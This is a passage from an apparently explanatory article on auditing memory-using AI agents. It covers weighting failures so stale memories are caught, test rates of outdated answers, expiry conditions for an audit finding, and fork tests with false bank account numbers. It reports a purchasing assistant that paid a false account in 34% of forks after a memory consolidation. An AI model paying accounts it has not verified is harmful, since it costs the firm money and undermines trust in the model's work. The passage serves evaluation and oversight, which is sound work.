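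Some changes are not announced, so the method also watches for answers that have become wrong. Many agents do this by adding a point to a memory's score when it helps and subtracting one when it fails. If a memory's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, it still succeeds three times out of four, so its score keeps rising. Zhou and colleagues show that to detect this change, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. With those weights, the evidence against the memory falls on average by 0.6 per use before the change and grows by 1 per use after it.

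In tests on questions whose answers the researchers edited, the method gave no outdated answers when every edit came with a notice. Without notices, cancelling answers on notice failed, and agents gave 810 outdated answers per 10,000 questions. Adding the weighted detector cut that rate to 66. The tests used open models with up to 8 billion parameters and an exact checker. A firm may have no such checker for payments and may learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains weeks later, which would slow both the certificate and the detector.

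### An expiry date for the assistant's clean result

The auditor can state in the finding when it needs renewal. For the purchasing assistant, the auditor might write that the agent made no wrong payments in 300 test invoices, run from a memory snapshot with a stated hash, so its failure rate is below 1% for that memory and invoices of that kind. The finding would lapse after 200 more runs, or earlier if the provider changes the model or a consolidation rewrites a note about a supplier's bank details.

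The firm can check for a lapse of the last kind without immediately running 300 new tests. It can start ten forks for each supplier whose note has changed, using a stand-in for the bank and an invoice with a false account number. If the firm had done this after the September consolidation, and the assistant failed at the 34% rate of the later forks, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one of the ten paid the false account. This check works only if someone has already thought to test a false account number.
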